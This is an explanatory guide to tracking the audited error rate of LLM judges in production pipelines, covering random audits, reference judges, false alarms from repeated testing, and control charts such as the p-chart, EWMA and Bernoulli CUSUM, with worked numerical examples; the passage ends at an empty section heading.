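# Monitoring audited error rates over time when judges and tasks change

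## What is an audited error rate, and what can change it?

An audited error rate is an estimate of how often an automated judge accepts something it should have rejected. The judge is usually a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that passes or fails answers, summaries, pieces of code or other items. People use a model because there are far too many items for experts to read, but experts can check a small random sample of the ones that passed. The audited error rate is the share of that sample that is wrong. Tracking it from day to day can help people notice if the accepted items are getting worse.

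### From incoming item to audit

The judge accepts or rejects each item, which another model has often written. A rejected item is revised or discarded. An accepted item moves on without further review, perhaps to a customer or into the next model's training data. Meanwhile, an expert examines a few accepted items, drawn at random, and decides whether each one is right. This check is the *audit*, and the answer it treats as correct is the *reference label*.

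*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline at Netflix, where a language model writes short notes on why a viewer might like a title. Judges check every note against three must-have criteria. A note that fails goes back to the writing model with the judge's reason, up to three times, and the system drops it if it still fails. Over 75% of the notes eventually pass. The system handles hundreds of thousands of notes a week, and people rate about 300.

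Judges also select training data. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a judge sorted records of AI agents at work. Of these, 2,871 passed every criterion and became training examples, while 1,542 had at least one error. Automatic checks of this sort can miss many errors. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on synthetic programming tasks, drew 150 tasks at random from its training data and checked them by hand. The supposedly correct solution was wrong in 12.7% of them, although automatic verification had approved the set. With only 150 tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 19%.

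### Why the audits must be random

The errors that matter here are among accepted items that nobody has complained about, since rejected items and items that draw complaints get attention anyway. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where the team estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Users leave many harms unreported, and some do not report content they went looking for. The measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

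Medical researchers call the underlying mistake verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented screening programme with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and the biopsy finds disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, who correspond to accepted items, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But 50 in 75 implies about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal scans, and 5 in 40 implies about 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the scan catches 67 of 117, or 57%. The corrected figure holds only if the 40 were no sicker than the other 360, which is a reasonable assumption if they were drawn at random but not if a doctor chose them on a hunch.

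A random audit can give items different chances of selection, as long as those chances are known. If each accepted item has a 1% chance of an audit, each error found represents 100 errors among all accepted items. Suppose instead that 10,000 risky items each have a 3% chance and 40,000 ordinary items each have a 0.5% chance, which makes 500 audits in all, and that the audits find 18 errors among the risky items and 2 among the ordinary ones. The raw error rate is 20 in 500, or 4%. The correct estimate divides each count by its chance of audit: 18/0.03 + 2/0.005 = 1,000 errors in 50,000 items, or 2%. Dobi and colleagues do this on a large scale, using a risk score to sample suspicious content more often and weights to correct for the oversampling. When an expert picks whatever looks interesting, the chances are unknown, so the error rate can't be corrected this way.

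Auditing only the items about which the judge was unsure can miss errors that different judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), these shared errors were most frequent among the verdicts in which the cheaper judge was most confident. A second automated judge would also miss many of them.

Random audits work however bad the judge is. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, attribute this to the evaluator's control over the design. They compared random audits with the common shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct all later results. In their simulation of four AI agents, the shortcut biased an agent's success rate by as much as 24.5 percentage points, while random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human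 Auditing* (2026) reports tests with deliberately skewed judges, and with judges that all failed together on about 8% of the items. The statistical guarantee held in both cases, and better judges only reduced the number of human labels needed.

A benchmark score cannot replace the audits either. Kong and colleagues built their benchmark so that about 54% of its examples were failures, a far higher share than in the notes their system generates, and they point out that agreement on the benchmark does not measure the defect rate in live traffic.

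### A pipeline in numbers

Suppose a judge accepts 50,000 items a day and experts audit a random 1% of them. The judge's usual error rate is 2%, and the people in charge want to catch a rise to 4%.

| Per day | Usual rate, 2% | After a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted items | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Audits | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the audits find, on average | 10 | 20 |
| Errors among all accepted items | 1,000 | 2,000 |
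| Errors that pass unseen | 990 | 1,980 |

These figures are averages, and the daily count varies by chance. When nothing is wrong, it falls between 5 and 15 on roughly nine days in ten. After the rise, about one day in seven still has 15 errors or fewer, so a single day with 14 errors could occur with or without the rise. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, borrow two terms for this distinction from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the scatter that any working system shows, and special-cause variation is an unexpected change in the system itself.

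The *baseline rate* is the error rate when nothing is wrong, and it is also estimated from audits. Finding 10 errors in one day's 500 audits only narrows it to between about 1% and 3%. Thirty such days, with 300 errors in 15,000 audits, narrow it to between 1.8% and 2.2%.

### Four things that move the rate

The arithmetic behind the rate is short. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) writes the share of items that a judge accepts as

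q = sθ + α(1 − θ),

where θ is the share of incoming items that are correct, s the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and α the share of wrong items that it accepts. The error rate among accepted items is then α(1 − θ)/q. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 incoming items are correct, and that the judge accepts 98% of those and 18% of the wrong ones. It accepts 882 correct items and 18 wrong ones, and 18 in 900 is 2%.

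An update to the judge can change s and α. The supplier may replace the model, or a colleague may rewrite the instructions. Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that such changes can alter behaviour while the surrounding product's code stays the same. If the new judge accepts 36% of wrong items where the old one accepted 18%, the error rate rises to 36 in 918, or 3.9%.

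A shift in the task mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of task among the incoming items, can have the same effect without any change to the judge. If harder tasks raise the share of wrong incoming items from 10% to 18.5%, the same judge's error rate reaches 4%. The judge may also be weaker on some kinds of task than on others. Ameur and colleagues cite a benchmark of web-browsing agents in which one judge recognised 84% of the successes among the shortest runs and 18% among the longest, though they warn that length alone may not be the cause. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to describe a fixed judge agreeing less with people because the cases have changed, which is confusing because the judge itself has not changed.

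Many judges give each item a score, and someone sets the threshold for passing. Lowering that threshold lets in extra items that looked doubtful. If 5,000 more items a day pass and 24% of them are wrong, the total becomes 2,200 errors in 55,000 items, again 4%. How likely the extra items are to be wrong depends on how well the score tracks correctness, and sometimes it hardly does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how well one cheap judge's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.57 to 0.70 on six test sets and 0.49 on a seventh.

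Finally, the people or models that supply the reference labels can change, which can move the audited rate even when the quality of the accepted items stays the same. If auditors began marking one correct item in fifty as wrong, the audited rate would rise from 2% to almost 4%. Auditors do differ by about this much. *Dual Optimal* (2026) had a language model and a graduate student separately audit accepted items from a newly built dataset, and the model's audit gave a higher error rate on all nine criteria. A team that replaced the student with the model halfway through the year would see its audited error rate rise.

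All four changes can produce the same 4%, so the rate by itself does not identify its cause.

### The judge and the reference judge

Because expert time is expensive, some teams use a stronger model, the reference judge, to supply the reference labels. People tend to call both this model and the one being audited "the judge". In this section, the judge is the model that decides which items pass, and the audited error rate measures its mistakes. Those mistakes are identified using the reference judge's labels, so any errors in the labels distort the measurement.

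At Netflix the roles are easy to tell apart, since a model does the accepting and the majority verdict of at least three human raters counts as the truth. At Pinterest a language model labels the daily sample, which makes it a reference judge, and experts check a random subset of its labels. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines a set-up with models in both roles, where a cheap model scores every output of a product and an expensive model scores some of them to provide the truth. When the measured quality falls, the product may have got worse, or the expensive model may have changed after a silent update. If the team guesses wrong, it may withdraw a sound product or dismiss a real decline as a change in the reference judge.

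Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than an audit. *From Procedures to Permissions* compared its judge, GLM-5.2, with GPT-6 Sol on 100 randomly chosen records, and the two agreed on 91% of the decisions. This is a fair test of whether the choice of judge matters much, but it doesn't measure how often both models accepted the same bad record.

### False alarms and detection delay

A *false alarm* is an alarm that goes off although the error rate has not risen beyond what people are willing to tolerate. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of audits, between a real change and the alarm. Suppose that the team in the example above sounds the alarm whenever one day's 500 audits turn up at least a certain number of errors. The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count, yields these averages:

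| Errors in a day that trigger the alarm | Time between false alarms, at 2% | Delay after a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 12 days | 1.1 days |
| 20 or more | 320 days | 1.9 days |
| 25 or more | 73 years | 6.6 days |

The delay includes the day of the alarm. A trigger of 15 catches the rise almost at once, but it also causes two or three needless investigations a month. A trigger of 25 almost never causes one, but it takes nearly a week to catch the rise, with 1,000 extra wrong items each day. Changing the trigger therefore reduces either false alarms or delay while increasing the other. To reduce both, the team needs more audits or a rule that makes better use of them, such as one that combines evidence from several days.

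Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show the same trade-off in a simulated stream of numbers whose average rises slightly after observation 500. Their method keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm at observation 112. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) mentions the extreme case, in which declaring a change before it happens avoids any delay but is a false alarm.

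### Harmful and harmless changes

A working pipeline is always changing, and most changes call for no action. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should respond only to harmful changes. In one of their examples, the data fall into two widely separated classes, and the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. This is a large shift, but a model that could tell the classes apart before can still do so. Likewise, the questions a judge receives might change from mostly history to mostly chemistry while its error rate stays at 2%. A monitor that tracked the questions would raise an alarm, although the audited error rate would give no reason for one.

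Podkopaev and Ramdas call a change harmful if it raises the error rate above a baseline by more than a tolerance fixed in advance; a smaller rise, or a fall, is benign. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise measures harm as an excess over the error under normal conditions. With a baseline of 2% and a tolerance of one percentage point, a rise to 2.6% is benign and a rise to 4% is harmful. Because nobody knows the baseline exactly, Podkopaev and Ramdas add the tolerance to the highest baseline that the earlier data plausibly support. With the thirty days of audits above, the alarm would sound only on good evidence that the rate had passed about 3.2%.

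The tolerance can't be calculated from a formula. A tolerance of one percentage point allows up to 500 additional wrong items a day, which may be reasonable for notes about films but is much too high for medical advice.

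## Why does checking the rate again and again cause false alarms?

Suppose the audit team tests each day's 500 audits at the 5% level. It then sounds the alarm only on a count of errors so high that a healthy day, one on which the true rate is still 2%, would reach it at most 5% of the time. Here the trigger is 16 errors. One such test carries a small risk, but the team runs another tomorrow on 500 new audits, and that test can go wrong too. The chance that all thirty tests in a healthy month stay quiet is 0.95^30, about 21%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

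1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%.

With a trigger of 16 errors, the exact figure is 76%, because error counts are whole numbers and a healthy day reaches 16 errors 4.7% of the time. The guide to glide, a software library for monitoring deployed systems, gives the general formula for the chance of a false alarm after t tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)^t. With one test a day at the 5% level, that chance reaches 99% after 90 days. Viewed on its own, a 16-error day seems statistically significant, and anyone who sees it may well start searching for a fault in the judge.

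### Re-testing the running total

The team might instead pool its audits, testing each day's results together with all the earlier ones. It would then test 500 audits on the first day, 1,000 on the second and 15,000 on the thirtieth. Successive tests share most of their data, so they tend to agree. If each result is the pooled error rate's distance from the baseline in standard errors, the correlation between the results on day n and a later day m is √(n/m). Between days 29 and 30 this is 0.98, so the extra test adds little risk of a false alarm. Between days 30 and 120 it is 0.5, so the later test could easily raise a false alarm even if the earlier one did not.

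Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the size of the effect in 1969, with medical trials in mind. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures for a 5% test that researchers repeat after every new pair of subjects, when there is no real difference to find:

| Tests so far | False-alarm chance, continuous measurements | False-alarm chance, yes-or-no outcomes |
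|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The yes-or-no figures are lower because a handful of such outcomes can't be significant. Even five identical results in a row have a 6% chance when yes and no are equally likely. Audit results are also yes or no, but each daily look adds 500 of them, so the total behaves much more like a continuous measurement. For thirty daily looks, the table therefore suggests a false-alarm chance of between 25% and 32%, counting alarms in either direction. That is much lower than 79%, but still five or six times the 5% that the team thought it had accepted.

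A recent simulation gives almost the same numbers. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect, testing after every 10 pupils per group. By the tenth test, 19.5% of the trials had produced a false positive, and by the hundredth, 37.6% had. A single test at the end gave a false positive in 5.1% of them.

The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly over time but never stops growing, and *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that it reaches 100% if the sample can grow without limit. The paper also tests a precaution in which the experimenter ignores a significant result until a sample-size calculator confirms that there are enough data for an effect of the observed size. After 10,000 observations, the false-alarm rate was still more than double the intended 5%. The calculator doesn't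 help much because its input is the same chance fluctuation that made the result significant. Discarding old data doesn't help either. In one of Li's comparisons, a rolling-window test at the 5% level raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams.

### Watching a confidence interval

Many teams would plot the error rate with a 95% confidence interval and investigate when the interval no longer includes the baseline. Each time they check whether it does, they repeat a statistical test. The usual interval, called a Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It contains the true value about 95% of the time at a single moment chosen in advance, but a team that keeps watching needs it to contain the true value at every moment.

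Ameur and colleagues measured the difference in 200 simulated streams of agent episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. They recalculated the interval after every episode, up to the 3,000th, and counted the streams in which it contained the true success rate at every check. With ordinary 95% intervals, this happened in 107 of the 200 streams, or 53.5%. In the other 93, at least one interval excluded the true rate. Allowing for the limited number of simulations, the true share of streams with no such error lies between about 47% and 60%.

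A confidence sequence is a series of intervals meant to contain the true value all at once. In the same check, its intervals did so in 99.5% of the streams, though they were wider on average at the final look than the ordinary intervals. The true rate never changed in this simulation, so the ordinary intervals failed because of chance and repeated checking, not drift.

### Why not divide the 5%?

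One remedy is to make each test stricter. If the team plans thirty tests and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the month, it can run each one at 5%/30, or about 0.17%. The thirty chances then add up to no more than 5%, however the tests are related. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. In the running example, it raises the daily trigger from 16 errors to 21 and the average delay in detecting a rise to 4% from 1.2 days to 2.3. Dividing by 365 to cover a year raises the trigger to 24 and the delay to 4.8 days.

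Dividing the threshold by the number of tests makes each test barely stricter than necessary when the tests use separate days' audits. It makes them much too strict when they share data, as they do with a running total. A total that is too high on day 29 is usually still too high on day 30, so adding up the two chances counts one false alarm twice. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe the two-page note in which McPherson gave doctors a table of better thresholds. With ten looks at accumulating data, each test can use a threshold of 1.07%, while division would allow only 0.5%. For twenty looks, Ludbrook gives 0.8%, against 0.25% by division. The problem gets worse the more often the team looks. If it re-tested the total after every audit, it would have to divide the threshold by 15,000 each month, although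 each total differs from the previous one by a single audit.

Medical trials avoid this problem by fixing a schedule of tests. Patra and Jha give the example of a trial with one test halfway through, at a threshold of about 0.5%, and a final test at about 4.8%, which together keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. An audit stream usually has no final test, and dividing 5% equally among an unlimited number of tests leaves nothing for any of them.

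The team could instead give the days unequal shares that add up to 5% over an endless future. One such scheme gives day t a share of 5%/(t(t + 1)), which is 2.5% on the first day and 0.8% on the second. This scheme is valid, but the shares soon become tiny. By the end of the first year, a single day would need 30 errors to set off the alarm, and a rise in the error rate to 4% would go unnoticed for about seven weeks on average. A rule that combined evidence across days would do better, though it would still have to limit the risk over an endless future.

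### What a monitor can guarantee

"Few false alarms" can mean several things. Let T be the day of the first alarm, with T = ∞ if there never is one, and let P₀ and E₀ stand for probability and average when nothing has changed. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, distinguishes these guarantees:

- A bound on the *false-alarm probability*: P₀(T < ∞) ≤ α. However long the monitor runs, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α.
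- A bound up to a fixed date H: P₀(T ≤ H) ≤ α. After that date, there is no guarantee.
- A minimum *average run length*, or ARL: E₀[T] ≥ γ. The average wait for a false alarm is at least γ.

A bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm implies the other two guarantees. It covers every date H, and because some healthy streams never set off an alarm, the average wait for a false alarm, called the average run length (ARL), is infinite. A minimum ARL implies much less.

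With a daily trigger of 20 errors, a healthy day sets off a false alarm with probability p = 0.0031. The chance of getting through t days without one is (1 − p)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, so a false alarm is certain to come eventually. The chance of at least one is 9% within a month, 68% within a year and 99.7% within five years. The wait for the first false alarm follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/p, which gives the 320 days in the earlier table of triggers. Half of all healthy streams have a false alarm by day 221, well before the average, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

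*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows more generally that if each test has at most a chance α of a false alarm, regardless of earlier results, the ARL is at least 1/α. For a daily 5% test, that is at least 20 days. If earlier results can affect the chance, as they can when tests share data, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1/(2α) + 1/2, or 10.5 days for the same test.

### Early alarms behind a large ARL

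A monitor with a high ARL can still have a substantial chance of an early false alarm. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), a study of heart attack patients, describes a monitor with an ARL of 180 measurements and a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60. Reducing that chance to 5% required an ARL of about 1,203. By the same arithmetic, an audit team that wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year needs an ARL of about 7,100 days, or nineteen and a half years.

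That conversion assumes that the risk is the same every day, but a minimum ARL doesn't guarantee this. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a monitor that sounds a false alarm at the first step half of the time and at the seventh step otherwise. Its ARL is 4, the same as that of a monitor with a steady 25% risk. A more realistic chart in the same paper has an ARL of 100 but a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation, compared with 1% for a chart with constant risk. People sometimes want extra sensitivity at the start because it helps catch a system that was faulty from the beginning. Ramdas's chart catches an immediate shift of one standard deviation on the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the constant-risk chart, but it is slower to catch later shifts.

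The 5% test on a running total has an infinite ARL. Let S be the sum of the deviations from the baseline when the alarm goes off, and σ² the variance of one day's deviation. If the average of T were finite, the average of S² would equal σ² times the average of T, by an identity due to the statistician Abraham Wald. But the alarm only goes off when S is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so S² is at least 3.84σ²T, and its average is at least 3.84σ² times the average of T. This contradicts Wald's identity, so the average of T must be infinite. The test would therefore look perfect if judged by its ARL alone, even though it produces a false alarm within ten looks in nearly one healthy stream in five, and eventually in all of them.

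The problem is milder with more conventional monitors. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that, for a broad class of them, the wait for a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous version of the geometric one, as the alarm threshold rises. The ARL then determines the chance of a false alarm by any date, and the conversion above works well. For other monitors, the team should ask for the chance of a false alarm in the first month as well as the ARL. Some methods, including the e-detectors that Ramdas studies, have a built-in limit on early alarms.

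### Which guarantee suits an audit team?

Whether to set a minimum average run length (ARL) depends mostly on what happens after an alarm. If someone spends an afternoon looking at recent errors, finds nothing and restarts the monitor, a minimum ARL makes sense. The team can tolerate an occasional false alarm and use the ARL to estimate how many to plan for. An organisation with 40 judges, each with its own monitor and a trigger of 20, should expect a false alarm from one of the monitors every eight days, so it may want a much larger ARL for each.

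Bounding the chance of a false alarm up to a fixed date suits a judge with a known end date, such as one the team will replace in 90 days. In that case, a trigger of 23 errors keeps the chance of any false alarm before the replacement to about 2%, and the alarm comes an average of 3.6 days after the error rate rises to 4%.

If an alarm means withdrawing the judge or telling customers that their data may be wrong, the team has good reason to limit the probability of a false alarm. With a limit of 5%, for example, a healthy judge would have at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, so nobody could object that the team kept looking until something turned up. However, a test with this guarantee detects real effects more slowly. When Patra and Jha simulated a reading app that had a real effect, such a test had found the effect in 21% of trials by the time there were 200 pupils in each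 group, while a single test planned for that size found it in 52%.

The bound also applies only to one uninterrupted run of the monitor. If a team restarts it every month, each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one over a year can reach 46%.

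## How do control charts and CUSUM track an error rate?

A control chart plots a measurement over time alongside a limit that chance variation rarely crosses. Walter Shewhart devised the first one at Bell Labs in 1924 to separate chance variation in manufactured parts from faults worth investigating. His basic chart tests each batch of data separately. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates evidence across observations, so it tends to detect a small but lasting rise sooner. People usually set up both kinds of chart to have a chosen average run length (ARL).

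In *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, Woodall urges people to keep two stages of the work separate. They first use past data to check that the process is stable and estimate its normal rate, and start monitoring only after that. Suppose for now that the audit team has finished the first stage and knows that its baseline error rate is 2%.

### The daily proportion chart

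The proportion chart, or p-chart, plots the share of each day's audits that turn out wrong. Its upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the baseline rate and n the number of audits. With a baseline of 2% and 500 audits, one standard error is 0.63 percentage points and the limit is about 3.9%. Nineteen errors make 3.8% and twenty make 4%, so the chart signals at 20 errors. This is the middle trigger in the earlier table, with a false alarm every 320 days on average. After a rise to 4%, an average day has 20 errors, so the chart signals on about half of days.

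Many users add rules to catch weaker patterns. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) also count it as a signal when two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard errors from the baseline, or when eight in a row fall on the same side of it. These rules help detect small rises, but each one adds false alarms.

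### When errors are rare

With only 50 audits a day, the same formula gives a limit of 7.9%, so the chart signals at 4 errors. Under the binomial distribution, this causes a false alarm on 1.8% of days, or once every 56 days. A limit of three standard errors should cause one on only 0.13% of days, or about once in two years.

The formula relies on the normal distribution, which is symmetrical. A healthy day with 50 audits has one error on average. The count can't fall below zero but can reach 3 or 4, so high counts are more common than under a symmetrical curve. Neuburger and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the expected number of errors per batch should be at least 5. The 50-audit chart doesn't meet this rule, because it has only 1 expected error per batch. The 500-audit chart has 10, which is enough, although its true false-alarm chance is still 0.31%.

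The team could use exact binomial limits instead, but the trigger must be a whole number of errors, so it has few options. Raising the trigger from 4 errors to 5 lengthens the average wait for a false alarm from 56 days to about 310, but it also lengthens the average delay in detecting a rise to 4% from 7 days to 20. The team could also pool ten days of audits into one point, but then it would have to wait ten days for each point.

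Another family of charts counts the items between one error and the next, so it needs no batches. Errors occur every 50 audits on average at a 2% error rate, and every 25 at 4%. But a single gap is weak evidence of a rise. The shortest possible gap is two errors in a row, and at 2%, one error in 50 is immediately followed by another by chance. An alarm on that pattern would produce a false alarm about every 2,500 audits, or five days. In the comparison by Neuburger and colleagues, a chart of single gaps could not detect increases at all, though it could confirm that a low rate had fallen further.

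Combining several gaps works better. The "sets" method, which epidemiologists developed to monitor birth defects, signals after a fixed number of consecutive short gaps. In *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008) tested this method and two variants against a CUSUM that scores every item. The CUSUM was faster in almost every case.

### A weighted average

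The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots an average in which older results count for less and less. Each day's value is

λ × today's error rate + (1 − λ) × yesterday's value,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2 and 500 audits a day, the three-standard-error limit settles at about 2.6%, because averaging removes much of the scatter. Five days in a row with 15 errors each would cross it, although none of them would set off the daily proportion chart. A smaller λ gives the chart a longer memory. The plotted value is also easy to read, since it estimates the current error rate.

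### Building a CUSUM from yes-or-no audits

A CUSUM compares two explanations for each audit result: that the error rate is still 2%, and that it has risen to 4%. An error is twice as likely under the second explanation, so it counts as evidence for a rise. A correct item is slightly less likely under the second explanation, with a chance of 96% instead of 98%, so it counts slightly against. Taking logarithms of these ratios turns them into scores that can be added up:

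- an error scores ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693
- a correct item scores ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021

If w is the score of the latest audit, the running sum S follows the rule

new S = max(0, old S + w),

and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Statisticians call this version the Bernoulli CUSUM, after the name for a yes-or-no random outcome. A short run of audits might go like this:

| Audits | Result | Sum afterwards |
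|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 correct | 0 |
| 11 | Error | 0.69 |
| 12–31 | 20 correct | 0.28 |
| 32 | Error | 0.97 |
| 33–37 | 5 correct | 0.87 |
| 38 | Error | 1.56 |
| 39–118 | 80 correct | 0 |

The first ten correct items leave the sum at zero because it can't go lower. Three errors within 28 audits then push it to 1.56, and a long run of correct items brings it back down. One error raises the sum by about as much as 34 correct items lower it, so the sum tends to climb when more than 2.9% of audited items are wrong and to fall when fewer are. On an average day, the scores add up to −3.2 at a 2% error rate and +4.0 at 4%.

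The floor at zero keeps a judge's earlier good work from delaying the detection of later bad work. Without it, thirty healthy days would take the sum to about −95, and after a rise to 4% the sum would need another 24 days to climb back to zero. Woodall notes that medical writers call such a stored-up surplus "credit".

### How much sooner does the alarm come?

Each of the three daily triggers in the earlier table can be paired with a CUSUM that has the same ARL. The CUSUM figures below come from a standard approximation and assume that the sum is at zero when the rate rises to 4%.

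| Time between false alarms | Daily trigger | Delay, daily chart | CUSUM threshold | Delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 15 errors | 1.1 days | 3.5 | 0.7 days |
| 320 days | 20 errors | 1.9 days | 6.7 | 1.5 days |
| 73 years | 25 errors | 6.6 days | 11.1 | 2.6 days |

The gain is modest when the team tolerates about one false alarm a year, because a doubled error rate is already fairly easy to see in 500 audits. The gain is large when false alarms must be very rare.

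Neuburger and colleagues found the same ordering in hospital settings. They set each chart to an ARL of about 14,400 patients at a baseline rate of 1%, then raised the rate to 3%. The proportion chart took an average of 600 patients to signal, the EWMA chart 350 and the CUSUM 320. In their example of deaths after bowel cancer surgery at one hospital, with about 30 operations a month, the CUSUM signalled in month 9, the EWMA chart in month 12 and the proportion chart in month 13.

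Part of the Bernoulli CUSUM's advantage comes from updating after every item. Reynolds and Stoumbos found in 1999 that it also beat a CUSUM of grouped samples. An audit team that uploads its results once a day therefore loses some of the benefit.

The CUSUM's main drawback is that most people can't interpret a sum of 4.3. Woodall suggests displaying a simpler chart and running the CUSUM in the background to decide when a trend is significant. One such chart plots the total number of errors so far minus the number expected at the baseline. In the running example, it would fluctuate around zero while the error rate was at its baseline and climb by about 10 errors a day after the rise.

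### Setting the threshold

The threshold has no natural value, so the team has to choose one that gives the average run length (ARL) it wants. The simplest way is to simulate thousands of audit streams with a constant 2% error rate, record how long each takes to set off an alarm, and adjust the threshold until the average matches the target ARL.

An exact calculation is also possible. Mousavi and Reynolds (2008), in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, describe the trick that makes it work, which is to adjust the target rate very slightly. If the target is 3.92% instead of 4%, one error outweighs exactly 34 correct items. The sum then moves on a ladder, up 34 rungs for an error and down one for a correct item. Because the next position depends only on the current one, the sum is what mathematicians call a Markov chain. Let L(s) be the average number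 of audits still to come before an alarm when the sum is on rung s. At a steady 2% error rate,

L(s) = 1 + 0.98 × L(s − 1) + 0.02 × L(s + 34).

The 1 counts the next audit, and the other terms are the average waits after a correct item and after an error. When s = 0, a correct item leaves the sum unchanged, so L(0) replaces L(s − 1). At or above the threshold, L is zero. For an ARL of 320 days, this gives about 335 equations, which a computer solves at once. The ARL is L(0).

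*A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, uses exact results to settle a dispute over whether a CUSUM of the gaps between errors detects changes faster than one that scores every item. The two charts are the same, except that the gap version starts as if an error had just occurred. The earlier comparison that favored the gap version had overlooked this difference, and some of its simulated figures were also wrong.

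Starting the sum above zero is called a headstart, and it helps when a judge may be faulty from its first day. With a threshold of 6.7 and a start halfway to the threshold, the alarm for a judge that begins with a 4% error rate comes after about 0.9 days instead of 1.5, while the ARL falls by only 2% or 3%. Saccucci and colleagues recommend this halfway start and report that the chemical company DuPont used headstarts in more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day. The benefit fades once the sum has returned to zero.

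The team can also set the threshold to limit the chance of a false alarm before a fixed date. The R package in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) calculates such thresholds by simulation. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a year, the audit team needs a threshold of about 9.8. The delay in detecting a rise in the error rate to 4% is then 2.3 days, compared with 4.8 days when the 5% is divided among 365 daily tests, as in the previous section.

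With a fixed threshold, the chance of a false alarm can vary if conditions change from day to day. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends using simulations to reset the threshold at each step, so that the chance of a false alarm, given that none has occurred so far, stays constant. It cites earlier work that applied this method to error proportions from samples of varying size. An audit team could use the method if experts checked 500 items on weekdays and 100 on Sundays.

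### If the rise is not the one planned for

The 4% in the scores is a design choice, and the real rise may be smaller or larger. The next table compares the daily chart with three CUSUMs, each built for a different rise. All four have an ARL of 320 days.

| True rate after the rise | Daily chart | CUSUM built for 3% | CUSUM built for 4% | CUSUM built for 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2 days | 4.3 days | 5.2 days | 9.6 days |
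| 4% | 1.9 days | 1.7 days | 1.5 days | 1.8 days |
| 6% | 1.0 days | 0.8 days | 0.6 days | 0.5 days |

Each CUSUM is designed to detect a rise of a particular size, and a theorem shows that no other method with the same ARL detects that rise faster in the worst case. If the actual rise is moderately larger or smaller, the CUSUM is still nearly as fast as one designed for it. Neuburger and colleagues also found that the CUSUM was faster than the other charts for increases that differed from the planned one.

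The exception in the table is the CUSUM built for 6%, which takes longer than the daily chart to detect a rise to 3%. Its sum tends to climb only when more than 3.7% of audits find an error, so at 3% it tends to fall back towards zero and triggers an alarm only if errors happen to cluster by chance. Designing for the smallest rise that matters is therefore safer. If anything above 3% would be unacceptable, the team should build the CUSUM for 3% and accept a slightly later alarm for larger rises.

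### When the baseline is only an estimate

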